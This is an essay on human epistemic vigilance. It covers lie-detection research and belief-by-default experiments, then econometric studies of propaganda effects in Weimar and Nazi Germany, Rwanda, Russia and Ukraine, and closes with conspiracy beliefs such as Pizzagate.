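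A speaker who expects doubt can offer reasons. Suppose Andy says that his and Barbara's friend Steve doesn't seem to have a new girlfriend, and Barbara believes he does. She mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy may already know this, and he can draw the conclusion without taking her word for it. Arguments therefore let listeners change their minds without trusting the speaker, which source vigilance alone would not allow. Mercier and Sperber proposed that human reasoning evolved for exchanges like this, in which speakers produce arguments and listeners evaluate them. They think this explains why people search so readily for evidence on their own side, a habit that helps them persuade others even though it hinders them when they reason alone.

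The evidence on how adults judge sources was thinner. Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov showed people photographs of faces, either for a tenth of a second or for as long as they liked. Trustworthiness ratings from the two conditions correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.52 for competence. Sperber and colleagues conclude that looking for signs of trustworthiness is among the first things people do when they see a new face. Michaelian answers that a fast, stable judgement can still be wrong. For example, people trust baby-faced strangers more, though there is no apparent reason to think they are more honest.

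### Which puppet to believe

Much of the experimental evidence came from children. At 16 months they notice when someone uses a familiar word for the wrong thing, and by the age of two they often try to correct statements they think are false. Most three-year-olds trusted what they saw when a group gave wrong answers in a version of Asch's experiment.

Fabrice Clément, Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris (2004) introduced two puppets to children aged three to five. The children could see that one puppet always answered correctly and the other gave strange answers. The four- and five-year-olds then tended to prefer what the reliable puppet told them, but when it contradicted something they had seen, they relied on what they had seen. The three-year-olds did neither consistently.

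Olivier Mascaro and Sperber (2009) tested children's vigilance towards dishonesty. Three-year-olds trusted a puppet described as kind over one described as mean. But when told that a puppet was a "big liar" who always told lies, they still tended to believe it, while children of four and over concluded that the opposite of what it said was true. In another experiment, a mean puppet did not want the child to find a sweet, and older children were better at working out that it would mislead them about the hiding place. At around four, children also become better liars and begin to pass the standard tests of understanding that other people can hold false beliefs.

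These experiments count against the idea that young children believe everything. But Michaelian points out that in each of them the children either heard in advance who was unreliable or could see it for themselves. The experiments didn't test whether children could spot a liar without such help. He adds that in most adult conversations, people have no direct evidence of the speaker's reliability. That is probably too pessimistic about friends, colleagues and relatives, whose track records people know fairly well, but it is true of strangers, who are the source of many messages in large societies.

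### Lie detection barely better than chance

Michaelian's main objection rests on many studies of lie detection. In a typical experiment, people watch videos of strangers, some lying and some telling the truth, and judge who is lying. They are correct about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

One reason is that liars show few visible signs, and people look for the wrong ones. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64 percent said that liars look away. The psychologist Aldert Vrij reviewed 46 studies of this sign, as Michaelian reports. In five, liars averted their gaze more than honest people, in six they did so less, and in the other 35 there was no difference. Neither training nor police experience improves detection much. Studies of close relationships have not found the improvement that defenders of vigilance might expect when people judge friends rather than strangers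 on video.

If people could detect lies only by watching the speaker, vigilance would fail the payoff test. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 review of lie-detection studies found an overall accuracy of 54 percent, but people recognised 61 percent of the honest statements and only 47 percent of the lies. In the notation used above, h is 0.61 and d is 0.53. If the other values from the example stay the same, checking prevents losses of 0.2 × 0.47 × 3 = 0.28 but causes losses of 0.8 × 0.39 + 0.05 = 0.36, so a listener who relied on the speaker's behaviour would do worse than one who believed everything.

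Michaelian thinks even the four points above chance come from a few very bad liars. He takes this explanation from the communication researcher Timothy Levine, who compares lie detection to a true-or-false exam with 100 questions. If ten are so easy that everyone gets them right and the other 90 are so hard that everyone guesses, the average score is 10 + 45 = 55. Students would all score about the same, and studying would hardly help. Likewise, people detect lies about equally well but vary greatly in how well they lie. According to Michaelian, people therefore trust by default and check deliberately only when a speaker behaves oddly.

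Michaelian infers that communication survives because most speakers are honest. If listeners can rarely detect lies and communication has not collapsed, lying must be uncommon, and the few surveys of everyday lying support this. Lying is also hard and risky. Liars have to invent a consistent story, suppress the truth and watch the listener for signs of suspicion. Most people have learned to feel bad about lying, and a known liar loses credibility. Because honest speakers avoid these burdens, Michaelian argues, speech can be reliable even though it takes little effort. He compares it to the badge of dominance that some sparrows wear, which seems to take little effort to produce but still indicates fighting ability.

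### Are speakers honest because hearers are vigilant?

Sperber accepted that speakers are mostly honest but disagreed about the reason. In *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013), he argued that their honesty is to a large extent an effect of their audience's vigilance. Fare-dodging works the same way. If inspectors board the trains often, few people travel without a ticket, so an inspector may check hundreds of passengers without catching anyone and still be useful as a deterrent.

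In the payoff inequality, this means that q depends on d. A speaker who gains g from a successful lie and suffers a penalty p for a detected one expects to benefit from lying when dg > (1 − d)p. If listeners accept 40 percent of lies, a penalty two-thirds as large as the gain is enough to remove the expected benefit. If they accept every lie and never find out later, no penalty can deter him, because he never incurs it.

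Michaelian grants that people often discover lies later, from physical evidence or from what others tell them, but he does not count this as vigilance, which he defines as detecting deception as it happens. He is right that vigilance, defined this narrowly, does little. But a listener who compares today's promise with last month's behaviour is judging a source's honesty, which is vigilance as Sperber and colleagues defined it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to call such checks. Even the effort of keeping a story consistent matters mainly because someone might notice a contradiction.

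Other evidence favours Michaelian. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies in which people privately rolled a die or tossed a coin and were paid according to the result they reported. Nobody could catch an individual liar, yet participants gave up on average about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Many people, then, stay honest even when no listener can check what they say. Sperber could reply that they may have acquired the habit among parents and friends who did check, and the same research found that people care about appearing honest as well as being honest. The stakes were also mostly small. Still, these experiments make it hard to believe that vigilance alone keeps speakers honest.

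### Whether people learn to be vigilant

The evolutionary argument shows that checking what others say can be beneficial, but it does not show that people inherit the ability to do so. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argued in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that many seemingly specialised human mental skills are cultural, and that children learn them from other people using general learning abilities. On this view, parents might teach children to distrust flatterers much as they teach them to read.

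The experiments with children do not show whether vigilance is inherited or learned. A four-year-old may distrust the lying puppet because an inherited ability has matured, or because another year with siblings has taught her about lies. Sperber and colleagues allow for both, writing that the mechanisms of vigilance may have emerged through biological and cultural evolution, and that social life supplies much of the input they need to develop.

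Whether vigilance is inherited or learned affects where it should fail. If people inherit a fixed set of cues, such as a friendly face, then fraudsters who contact them through new technology may be able to deceive them for a long time. If people learn, they can adapt within a few years, but only where they find out that they were wrong. A customer who pays for goods that never arrive learns not to trust the seller, but someone who believes a false report about a distant war may never discover the mistake. Inherited vigilance would have a similar weakness, since selection can't favour a check on errors that had no consequences. Both accounts therefore give reason to expect weak vigilance in politics, where a person's mistaken belief seldom harms that person.

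### Belief by default

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert challenged the idea of constant vigilance with experiments starting in 1990. He contrasted two old accounts of belief. Descartes thought that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to believe it. Spinoza thought, as Porot and Mandelbaum do now, that people first believe a claim and need a further step to reject it. If Spinoza was right, people who are too busy to take this step should end up believing falsehoods.

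Gilbert and his colleagues told people that they would learn Hopi words, then showed them sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. Sometimes a second task distracted them at that moment. Participants later tended to remember false sentences as true if they had been distracted. Distraction did not make them misremember true sentences in the same way, so it had not simply damaged memory.

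Sperber and colleagues object that participants had no reason to care whether the statements were true. Learning that a Monishna is not a star tells a person nothing useful, and someone who has to guess may reasonably assume that a statement is true because someone asserted it. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) repeated the experiment with statements whose falsity was informative. Learning that it is false that Patrick is a good father, for example, tells a person a good deal about Patrick. With these statements, the automatic acceptance disappeared.

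Tobias Richter and his colleagues (2009) varied what people already knew and found that distraction did not make participants accept false statements when they had firm background knowledge. In a further experiment, participants only had to judge whether a word was spelled correctly, but they were slower to answer yes when the word completed a sentence they knew to be false. They were apparently checking the sentence's truth even though the task did not require it, as one would expect if content vigilance is a by-product of understanding.

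One of Gilbert's later experiments withstands these objections better. In 1993 he and two colleagues asked people to read reports of robberies, in which they knew the red text was false, and recommend prison sentences. Distracted readers recommended sentences nearly twice as long when the false details made the crime worse as when they made it milder. The details had little effect on undistracted readers. These details were clearly relevant to the decision, but the readers knew nothing else about the robberies. They therefore had no beliefs that the details could contradict, and distraction could easily make them lose track of which details were false.

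Sperber and colleagues also object on logical grounds to the idea that people believe by default. Gilbert accepts that people become critical when circumstances call for it, but people could not recognise those circumstances if they were paying no attention to the risk of error. This seems right, though it shows only that people are minimally watchful. Together, the experiments suggest that people reject falsehoods quickly when they know something about the subject, and are much easier to mislead when they are both ignorant and busy.

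### Claims that become familiar

Repetition makes statements more believable, even to well-informed people. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino (1977) asked students three times, at two-week intervals, how confident they were that various statements were true. The statements sounded plausible, but few students would have known whether they were true. Confidence in the repeated statements, both true and false, rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale, while confidence in new ones did not change.

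Later researchers expected knowledge to protect people from the effect of repetition. Lisa Fazio and her colleagues (2015) tested this with statements such as "A sari is the name of the short pleated skirt worn by Scots." Repeating a statement raised its truth ratings even among people who could correctly name the kilt when asked. The usual explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to process, and that people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. They seem to rely on this ease even when they could have consulted what they know.

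The shortcut can be reasonable. If most statements are true, a statement one has heard before is more likely to be true than one somebody has just made up, and hearing it from several independent people is evidence for it. But one broadcaster repeating a claim five times provides no more evidence than one broadcaster saying it once. To distinguish repetition by one source from agreement among several, people must remember where they heard a claim, and Michaelian notes that this kind of memory is generally poor.

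Still, the effect of repetition is modest, typically less than half of the ordinary variation in ratings, and a few repetitions do not make most people believe an obvious falsehood. Most of these experiments also measured ratings rather than decisions, and few used claims that threatened the participants' interests or identity. Even so, the results contradict any version of the vigilance argument in which people accept a claim only for a good reason. A propagandist who can pay for repetition can make a claim somewhat more believable without becoming more trustworthy or offering a better argument.

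### Advice that people underuse

Studies of advice find the opposite error. In a typical experiment, a participant estimates a quantity, sees another person's estimate and can then revise. Researchers measure how far the participant moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. If she has no reason to think that she or her adviser knows more, she should usually move halfway toward the advice, because their errors partly cancel out.

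Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000) studied how people use advice by asking them for the dates of historical events. Suppose a participant guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1850 and an adviser suggests 1890. The average of the two, 1870, is within a year of the correct date, 1869. But a typical participant gives the advice a weight of about 0.3, moving only 30% of the way toward it, to 1862. Across many such experiments, the average weight is between 0.3 and 0.4. People give more weight to advisers with a good record and to advice on hard questions.

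Responses varied considerably around this average. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick (2009) found that people often kept their own estimate unchanged, and sometimes adopted the adviser's outright, when averaging the two would usually have been more accurate. Yaniv and Kleinberger's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not those behind the adviser's. That is a sensible reason for caution in everyday life, but in the experiment this caution made people's estimates less accurate.

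Mercier regards this as evidence that people err towards stubbornness. It does contradict the idea that the public believes whatever it hears. But the advisers in these experiments had nothing to gain and the participants had already committed to an answer, so we can infer little from the results about how people respond to a skilled deceiver on a question they have never considered.

### From a vigilant listener to a stubborn public

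In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier extended the argument from individual listeners to whole populations. He used the kind of evidence on source and content vigilance gathered in his 2017 review to explain why mass persuasion so often fails. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* he goes further, arguing that vigilance makes us "largely immune to mass persuasion".

The step from individuals to crowds is reasonable, within limits. A friend can win someone over because she has earned his trust over years, knows what he believes and can answer his objections. A poster or broadcast sends everyone the same message and can't respond to one person's doubts, and the audience often knows that the sender wants something. Most people then judge the message by how well it fits what they already think, so it mainly persuades those who were close to agreeing.

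Mercier also believes that openness and vigilance grew together, as better checks made it safe to accept a wider range of messages. He rejects the idea of an arms race in which gullible people gradually became more sceptical. Similarly, an animal that eats many kinds of food needs to be more careful about poison than one that eats only leaves. On this view, people who are too tired or distracted to use the more sophisticated checks should fall back on rejecting whatever doesn't fit their beliefs. Gilbert's distracted participants accepted false statements instead, but those statements contradicted nothing they believed, so his experiments do not test this prediction properly.

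His account makes other predictions that researchers can test outside the laboratory:

- Propaganda should work best on people who already lean towards its message, and it may fail or backfire among those who oppose it.
- A source that people trust should have more influence than one that merely reaches many people.
- Messages should seldom persuade people to make large sacrifices that they had no other reason to make.
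- False beliefs should spread widely only if they seem intuitively right or remain idle.
- People should reject useful truths more often than they accept harmful falsehoods, since Mercier told 80,000 Hours that they are too hard rather than too easy to influence.

A campaign that changed costly behaviour among people who had opposed its message and distrusted its source would be strong evidence against the theory. The theory is harder to refute than it may look, because success among sympathisers would not be strong evidence against it, and almost any successful message fits something its audience already believed. To avoid circularity, researchers have to measure those beliefs before the audience receives the message.

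The inference also goes beyond the evolutionary argument, which requires only that listeners gain on average. The vigilant listener in the example above does well even though she accepts 40 percent of lies, which is too many to call her largely immune. Humans also evolved without mass media, as Traditions of Conflict objects, so checks that worked in a small group may not work against professional persuaders. Michaelian makes a similar point about trust by default. It may have served people well in small groups, where lies came out sooner or later, but may serve them badly among strangers they will never meet again. The objection about mass media weakens the case for Mercier's certainty more than the case for his conclusion, since unfamiliar media could make people too suspicious as easily as too trusting.

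Another gap is that a person may have serious doubts and still pay. Mercier once gave twenty euros to a man who claimed to be a doctor with a lost wallet, and later found that no such doctor existed. He explains that it is awkward to tell a respectable-looking person to his face that he is a fraud. Samuel Thompson, the original "confidence man", exploited the same awkwardness around 1850. He pretended to be an old acquaintance, asked strangers whether they trusted him with their watch, and walked off with it. Traditions of Conflict argues that this makes deception look common rather than rare, because every society has polite conventions that a swindler can use. In the payoff inequality, embarrassment raises m, the cost of checking.

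Vigilance can also make deception more elaborate without making it rarer. Traditions of Conflict cites the anthropologist Manvir Singh, who attributes shamans' spectacular performances partly to competition to convince audiences of their supernatural powers. An audience that believed every such claim would not need a performance. Deceivers can also get past the check against existing beliefs by choosing messages their audience would like to believe.

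The most serious gap concerns the source of those existing beliefs, many of which came from earlier messages. Someone who has heard for years that a minority is dangerous will find the next such report plausible, and can accept it without any lapse in vigilance. Mercier can reply that the earliest messages had to persuade people who did not yet believe them. That is a good answer for adults with other sources of information, but a much weaker one for a child who hears the same thing from teachers, schoolbooks and the radio, and who has few beliefs of her own to set against it.

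## What propaganda achieved, measured since 2007

Researchers can't measure propaganda's effect by comparing a station's listeners with everyone else, because people choose what they listen to. Someone who tunes in to hate radio may have hated the same people before. Hovland avoided this problem during the Second World War by deciding which army units saw the films he was studying, but it would be unethical to run that experiment with incitement to murder. Economists and political scientists have instead used chance differences in where broadcasts could be received.

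Researchers can estimate a broadcast's effect by comparing places that receive it with similar places that don't. Hills weaken radio and television signals, so one village may hear a station clearly while another, a few miles away behind a ridge, gets only noise. If the two are otherwise alike, a later difference in their votes or their violence is probably due to the station. Researchers can make the same comparison when cable companies add a new television channel in one town but not the next for reasons unrelated to politics. Because hills also affect farming, roads and how quickly an army arrives, researchers compare places with similar terrain and check whether they already differed before the broadcasts began.

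### The persuasion rate

A difference in votes between two towns says little about how persuasive a station is, since it also depends on how many people listened and how many agreed already. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News effect*, corrected for both with a measure they called the persuasion rate:

persuasion rate = (difference in outcome ÷ difference in exposure) ÷ share not already persuaded

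Suppose a party wins 46% of the vote in towns with good reception of its station and 43% in towns with bad reception. In the first group 80% of people listen, and in the second 20% do. The extra 60 points of listeners produce 3 extra points of votes, so 5% of the additional listeners (3 ÷ 60) change their vote. But the station can win over only people who don't already support the party, about 60% of the population. Dividing 5% by 0.6 shows that it persuades about 8% of such listeners, or one in twelve.

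DellaVigna and Kaplan applied this to the American channel Fox News, which cable companies had introduced in only some towns by the 2000 presidential election. Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that had it, which implies that Fox convinced between 3 and 28 percent of its viewers to vote Republican. The range is wide because nobody knew exactly how many people watched. If the true audience was half the assumed size, the true rate is double the estimate. Their follow-up, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, gave a baseline estimate of 4 to 8 percent. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) confirmed the approximate size of the effect on the 2000 election with new data.

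Sung Jae Jun and Sokbae Lee showed in 2023 that the persuasion rate, as usually calculated, often overstates the share of persuadable people whom a message won over. Researchers usually measure the share "not already persuaded" across the whole population, but the people a new signal reaches may be more or less sympathetic than average. The rate also reflects only the net result, so a broadcast that wins over ten people and repels ten others has a persuasion rate of zero.

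A party can gain votes without changing anyone's mind if its sympathisers become more likely to vote. Imagine a town with 400 supporters of each of two parties and 200 people who stay at home. If a broadcast persuades 40 people to switch sides, its party leads by 80 votes and turnout stays at 80 percent. If it instead mobilises 40 sympathisers who would have stayed at home, the party leads by 40 and turnout rises to 84 percent. Turnout figures and surveys of attitudes can therefore help to distinguish persuasion from mobilisation. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox News affected turnout, so some of its influence was probably mobilisation.

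Propaganda can also lead to violence without changing anyone's opinion of the victims. A man who hates his neighbours may leave them alone because he fears the police. If he hears on the radio that the police approve of attacks, he may attack because he no longer expects to be punished, and he may well be right. Such a broadcast can do terrible harm without deceiving its listeners about anything that affects them.

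### Hitler's speeches and the Weimar radio

Hitler was convinced he was a powerful speaker, and so were the regional governments that banned him from speaking in public. Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927. By March 1933 he had made 455 public appearances before at least 4.5 million people in total, and the Nazi vote had risen from under 3 percent in 1928 to over 37 percent in July 1932. Many historians inferred that his speeches had won the party votes.

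Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, checked this against election results from about 1,000 counties and towns. They counted a county as visited if its main town lay within ten kilometres of one of Hitler's speeches. They matched each visited county with an unvisited one that he had been about as likely to choose, judging by factors such as the size of its electorate, the earlier Nazi vote, the distance to an airfield and whether Joseph Goebbels had spoken there. They then compared how much the Nazi vote changed in each. If the Nazis gained 15 points in both counties, for example, the visit had added nothing.

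Most of Selb and Munzert's estimates of the effect of Hitler's visits were within one percentage point of zero, and counties he visited several times did not differ systematically from those he visited once. Between the elections of 1928 and 1930, turnout in the visited areas fell by 2.4 points relative to the others, which hurt the Communists but did not change the Nazi vote. Selb and Munzert connect this with the violence that often accompanied Nazi rallies. If they are right, the early visits frightened some opponents into staying at home, without persuading or mobilising anyone.

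The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. President Hindenburg had limited the campaign to six days and did not campaign himself, while Hitler chartered a plane and spoke at 21 places. The visits gained him one to two percentage points where he spoke, according to IFLScience's *Hitler's inflammatory campaign speeches weren't the deciding factor in Nazi Party rise*, but he still lost clearly. His speeches may have had more effect in this campaign because voters heard less from the other side than in the others.

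This method can't detect an effect that reached the whole country at once. If newspapers carried a speech from Hamburg to every county in Germany, any effect on the vote would have appeared in visited and unvisited places alike. Selb and Munzert think such an effect was small, because most of the press was hostile or local and the Nazis' own paper sold poorly. They also measured only the effect of Hitler's appearances on top of the rest of his party's campaigning. Earlier researchers had found that the Nazi vote grew faster where the party held more local events, but the party may have held them where it was already growing.

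The German government controlled radio and, until 1933, mostly kept the Nazis off it. Maja Adena and four colleagues (2015) estimated radio signal strength across Germany from the position and power of the transmitters. After the Weimar government introduced pro-government political news, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with good reception. So state propaganda before 1933 influenced German voters against Hitler.

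### Radio and schools under the dictatorship

Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the radio, five weeks before the last election in which other parties could compete. In that election, good reception helped the Nazis, reversing the earlier pattern that Adena and her colleagues had found. The reversal is strong evidence that the broadcasts mattered, because differences in wealth or religion between places with good and bad reception hardly changed in five weeks and so can't explain it.

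It is less clear how the broadcasts affected listeners. By March 1933 the new government was arresting Communists and closing opposition newspapers, so listeners were hearing arguments for the Nazis and also learning who was now in charge. The later results are ambiguous in the same way. Radio helped the party enrol new members, but some of them surely joined to help their careers. It also increased denunciations of Jews to the authorities, but a person who denounced a neighbour in 1935 might have believed the propaganda, or might have wanted the neighbour's flat and understood that the police would now listen.

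Anti-Semitic broadcasts were most effective in places where anti-Semitism had historically been strong, and they backfired where it had been weak. This backlash would be hard to explain if listeners had only been learning what the regime would reward or tolerate, because that information was the same in every town. At least some listeners must have been judging the message by what they already thought of Jews.

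Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) looked for effects that outlived the Nazi regime. They used representative surveys of Germans from 1996 and 2006 to compare attitudes toward Jews by respondents' year and place of birth. Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were two to three times as likely as the population as a whole to be committed anti-Semites, defined as people who gave extreme answers to a whole series of questions. This generation's average opinions were also more hostile.

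These people had probably acquired their beliefs as children. Neither mobilisation nor a promise of impunity can explain their answers, because the regime had been gone for half a century and nobody gained anything by telling an interviewer that they disliked Jews. But the comparison is between generations, and this one also went through the war and the defeat at an impressionable age. Birth years alone can't separate the effects of schooling from those of the Hitler Youth, films, radio or the war.

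The differences between districts strengthen the case for indoctrination. Hostility rose most among people born in districts that had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914. Lessons that agreed with what children heard at home might produce that pattern, but war and defeat would not obviously do so. The pattern also means that the regime's control over schools was not enough by itself. Even in this generation, after up to twelve years of the same message from teachers, youth leaders and broadcasters, committed anti-Semites were a minority.

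This is the German evidence that fits the vigilance school's view least well, because some of what these children learned stayed with them for life. Mercier could say that they were not gullible, since trusting teachers is usually sensible. But a theory of why adults resist posters and speeches doesn't by itself explain what happens to a population that a government has educated from the age of six.

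### Rwanda's hate radio

Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least half a million people in Rwanda, most of them members of the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a popular station close to Hutu extremists in the government, had been on the air since 1993. It called for the extermination of the Tutsi and became the standard example of propaganda that causes mass killing.

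The political scientist Scott Straus (2007) concluded that the radio station RTLM was not a primary cause of the Rwandan genocide, and that its broadcasts mattered only in combination with violence that others had set in motion. He compared where and when people could hear RTLM with where and when the killing began. He also examined the broadcasts and found that much of the most inflammatory material went out after most of the killing had happened. The perpetrators he interviewed in prison talked mainly about fear and about pressure from local officials and other men who had come to fetch them.

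*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimates how much the radio station RTLM increased participation in the Rwandan genocide. Hills blocked the station's signal in some places, so Yanagizawa-Drott used the terrain to calculate which villages could receive it, then compared reception with how many of each village's inhabitants were later defendants in genocide trials. He estimates that about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10 percent of the total, took part because of the station. Both militia violence and killing by ordinary civilians rose where people could hear it.

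The two results are partly compatible. If RTLM accounts for a tenth of the participation, nine-tenths would have occurred without it, which is consistent with Straus's claim that the station was not a primary cause. They still conflict over whether RTLM caused that tenth. Yanagizawa-Drott knew where people could receive the station but not who listened to it, and many households had no radio. If few people listened in some villages with a good signal, something else about those villages, such as easier access for militias, may have produced part of the difference. Trials held years later are also an imperfect record of who killed. Straus's interviews are imperfect evidence too, because prisoners may not know, or may not admit, why they took part.

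To explain how RTLM might have worked, Yanagizawa's 2009 draft described the broadcasts as a noisy public signal about the value of violence. Unlike someone reading a leaflet alone, a man who hears the radio knows that his neighbours have heard it too, and can expect many of them to join in and nobody to stop them. In a 2012 version, Yanagizawa-Drott developed a model in which a broadcast can increase violence by making it easier to coordinate, in addition to any effect of its content on the individual listener.

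The pattern of the killing fits that account fairly well. RTLM increased militia violence in neighbouring villages as well as in those with reception, and these spillovers were larger than the direct effects. People beyond the station's range can't have been persuaded by its broadcasts, so they joined because of other people. In terms of the spread formula, the broadcasts produced the first recruits, and the militias then found more by direct contact.

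A later experiment also suggests that radio can more easily change people's sense of what others will accept than their own convictions. The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009) randomly assigned Rwandan communities to listen for a year to either a radio drama about reconciliation or one about health. The reconciliation drama changed how people behaved and what they thought their community considered proper, for example about marriage between groups, but had little effect on their personal beliefs. These results come from a soap opera and peaceful listeners in the 2000s, so they may not apply to RTLM and the killers of 1994. But Paluck could measure beliefs and norms separately, which nobody can do for the genocide.

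### Russian television, at home and in Ukraine

In *Media and Political Persuasion* (2011), Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, three of Adena's co-authors, studied how access to independent television affected the Russian parliamentary election of 1999. The only national channel independent of the government reached about three-quarters of the population, and whether an area could receive it depended largely on where old infrastructure happened to be. The government's party's vote share was 8.9 percentage points lower where the channel was available.

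This effect is many times larger than that of Fox News, and it came partly from people changing their minds. People who watched the channel were more likely to vote for the opposition than others who had stated the same voting intentions a month earlier. The government's party was only a few months old, so few voters had a settled opinion of it, and Klapper would have expected persuasion to succeed under those conditions. The result also shows that the state channels' success depended heavily on having no competitor, since a single one greatly reduced the party's vote.

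In 2014, Russian channels competed with domestic television in parts of Ukraine. Russia had annexed Crimea that spring and was backing an armed revolt in the east. Its television signal reached some Ukrainian settlements near the border but not others nearby. Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, compared that year's presidential and parliamentary election results between settlements with and without the signal, and surveyed voters about what they watched and thought.

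Russian television increased the vote for politicians opposed to the new Ukrainian government. The gains came from voters in places that had previously supported pro-Russian candidates. Voters who disliked Russia either did not respond or moved further away from it. According to Peisakhin and Rozenas, the survey showed that the broadcasts changed attitudes and did not just bring existing supporters to the polls.

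Such a split means that the same programme can win a party votes in one district and lose it votes in another, for example, if it raises support by 6 points among sympathisers and lowers it by 4 points among everyone else.

| Sympathisers in the district | Gain among sympathisers | Loss among others | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +4.2 points | −1.2 points | +3 points |
| 40% | +2.4 points | −2.4 points | 0 |
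| 30% | +1.8 points | −2.8 points | −1 point |

In the middle row, the programme won the party 2.4 percent of the district's voters and lost it just as many, so a researcher who looked only at the election result would conclude that it had no effect. The net effect was positive in the area Peisakhin and Rozenas studied because that area had a history of voting for pro-Russian candidates. A study further west could have found a negative net effect.

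Russian television had been crossing that border for years before 2014 and may have produced some of the earlier support for pro-Russian candidates. If so, the prior attitudes that made the 2014 broadcasts effective were partly the product of older broadcasts. Measuring attitudes just before a campaign can't show how people came to hold them.

### What Mercier makes of it, and how a weak effect can kill

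In *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier argues that Nazi propaganda largely failed except where it confirmed existing prejudices. He relies partly on the historian Ian Kershaw, who found that the regime never got most Germans to approve of killing disabled patients or to look forward to war. On this view, propaganda mostly gives people permission or a justification for what they already wanted to do. Where it seems to produce obedience, people may be obeying out of fear. Haifeng Huang (2015) found that Chinese students who knew more of their government's propaganda were no more satisfied with the government, but they thought it was stronger and were less willing to join a protest.

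The measurements support Mercier's view of the role of prior attitudes. In both Germany and Ukraine, the same broadcast attracted people who leaned towards it and repelled people who leaned away, a split that Le Bon's theory of suggestible crowds would not predict. The measurements also support a point Mercier stresses less, that propaganda's effect depends heavily on who else is allowed to speak. Listeners can compare a claim with other reports only if they have access to some. Hitler's speeches achieved almost nothing while his opponents controlled the radio, and Selb and Munzert conclude that Nazi propaganda took full effect only once the party was gaining control of the state and the media.

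Propaganda can be harmful even when its average effect is small. If Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is even roughly right, RTLM led tens of thousands of people to take part in the Rwandan genocide. His figure of 51,000 was about 0.7 percent of the country's roughly seven million inhabitants in 1994. An opinion poll of 1,000 Rwandans would have included about seven of them, too few to distinguish from chance, and an advertising or election campaign with an effect that small would be considered a failure.

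Elections are a misleading model for propaganda's effect on violence. In an election, a voter it repels cancels out one it attracts, but a listener disgusted by RTLM did not offset a murder unless he took the risk of hiding somebody. Killers also don't need a majority, as long as everyone else is too frightened or too indifferent to stop them.

The evolutionary argument predicts careful checking only where a mistake would hurt the listener, so it gives no reason to expect vigilance to prevent this. A German who believed lies about Jews in 1938, or a Hutu farmer who believed that his Tutsi neighbours were plotting against him, usually suffered little from the mistake and sometimes gained a flat or a field. Under Mercier's definition, such a person may not count as gullible, because the harm fell on someone else.

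## Conspiracy beliefs and whether they show gullibility, since 2016

Shortly before the November 2016 US presidential election, people on Twitter, 4chan and Reddit began to claim that Hillary Clinton and her campaign chairman, John Podesta, ran a child-trafficking ring from a Washington pizzeria, Comet Ping Pong. They took words such as "pizza" and "cheese" in Podesta's stolen emails for code, and said the children were in the restaurant's basement, although it has no basement. In a Public Policy Polling survey that December, 9 percent of registered voters said they thought Clinton was connected to such a ring, which would be more than ten million people.

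On 4 December Edgar Maddison Welch, a 28-year-old from North Carolina, drove to Washington to free children he believed were being held in a restaurant. He walked in with a rifle, fired at a locked door, found nobody behind it and surrendered. Other believers telephoned threats to the staff, and in 2019 a man started a fire inside the restaurant. But nearly all of the millions who professed the theory, known as Pizzagate, did nothing about it. Mercier gives the example of someone who left a one-star review complaining of undercooked pizza and of men who stared at his son. A bad review is a weak response to child slavery, which suggests that the reviewer believed the theory in a different way from Welch.

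### Why most believers stay at home

Sperber distinguished intuitive from reflective beliefs in a 1997 paper. Intuitive beliefs come from perception and automatic inference, and people use them without noticing, as when someone sees a car coming and doesn't step into the road. People hold reflective beliefs together with some reason for accepting them, such as "my priest says so", and may not draw the obvious consequences. A Christian can affirm that God is three persons in one without being able to say what follows from it. The journalist Jonathan Kay noticed that people who thought the US government had staged the attacks of 11 September 2001 met in open college auditoriums, although they believed the same government would kill to protect its secret.

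Many reflective beliefs are idle in this way, but some are not. A patient acts on a reflective belief when she takes a pill every day for twenty years because her doctor recommended it. Researchers therefore have to look at people's behavior to find out whether a belief is idle.

Mercier and Sacha Altay apply the distinction to rumours and conspiracy theories in *Do Cultural Misbeliefs Cause Costly Behavior?* (2022), a chapter in a book edited by Musolino, Sommer and Hemmer. They argue that most such beliefs have little effect on behaviour and do their holders little harm, and that the others mostly justify what people already wanted to do. This would explain why vigilant people still accept these beliefs. For example, a man in Ohio loses nothing by being wrong about a pizzeria in Washington, and may even benefit if his friends dislike Clinton too.

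The argument can become circular if it takes inaction as evidence that the belief was idle and action as evidence that believers wanted to act anyway. To avoid this, we need an experiment or a good comparison to test whether they would have done the same without the message.

### Whether more people believe conspiracy theories than before

*Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?* (Uscinski, Enders and colleagues, 2022) cites polls in which 73 percent of Americans think conspiracy theories are "out of control". To check whether belief had grown, Uscinski and his colleagues took questions about 37 theories from national polls dating back to 1966 and asked the public again in the same words. Belief had risen significantly for six theories, fallen for 15 and stayed about the same for 16. On average, belief in a theory fell by almost four percentage points.

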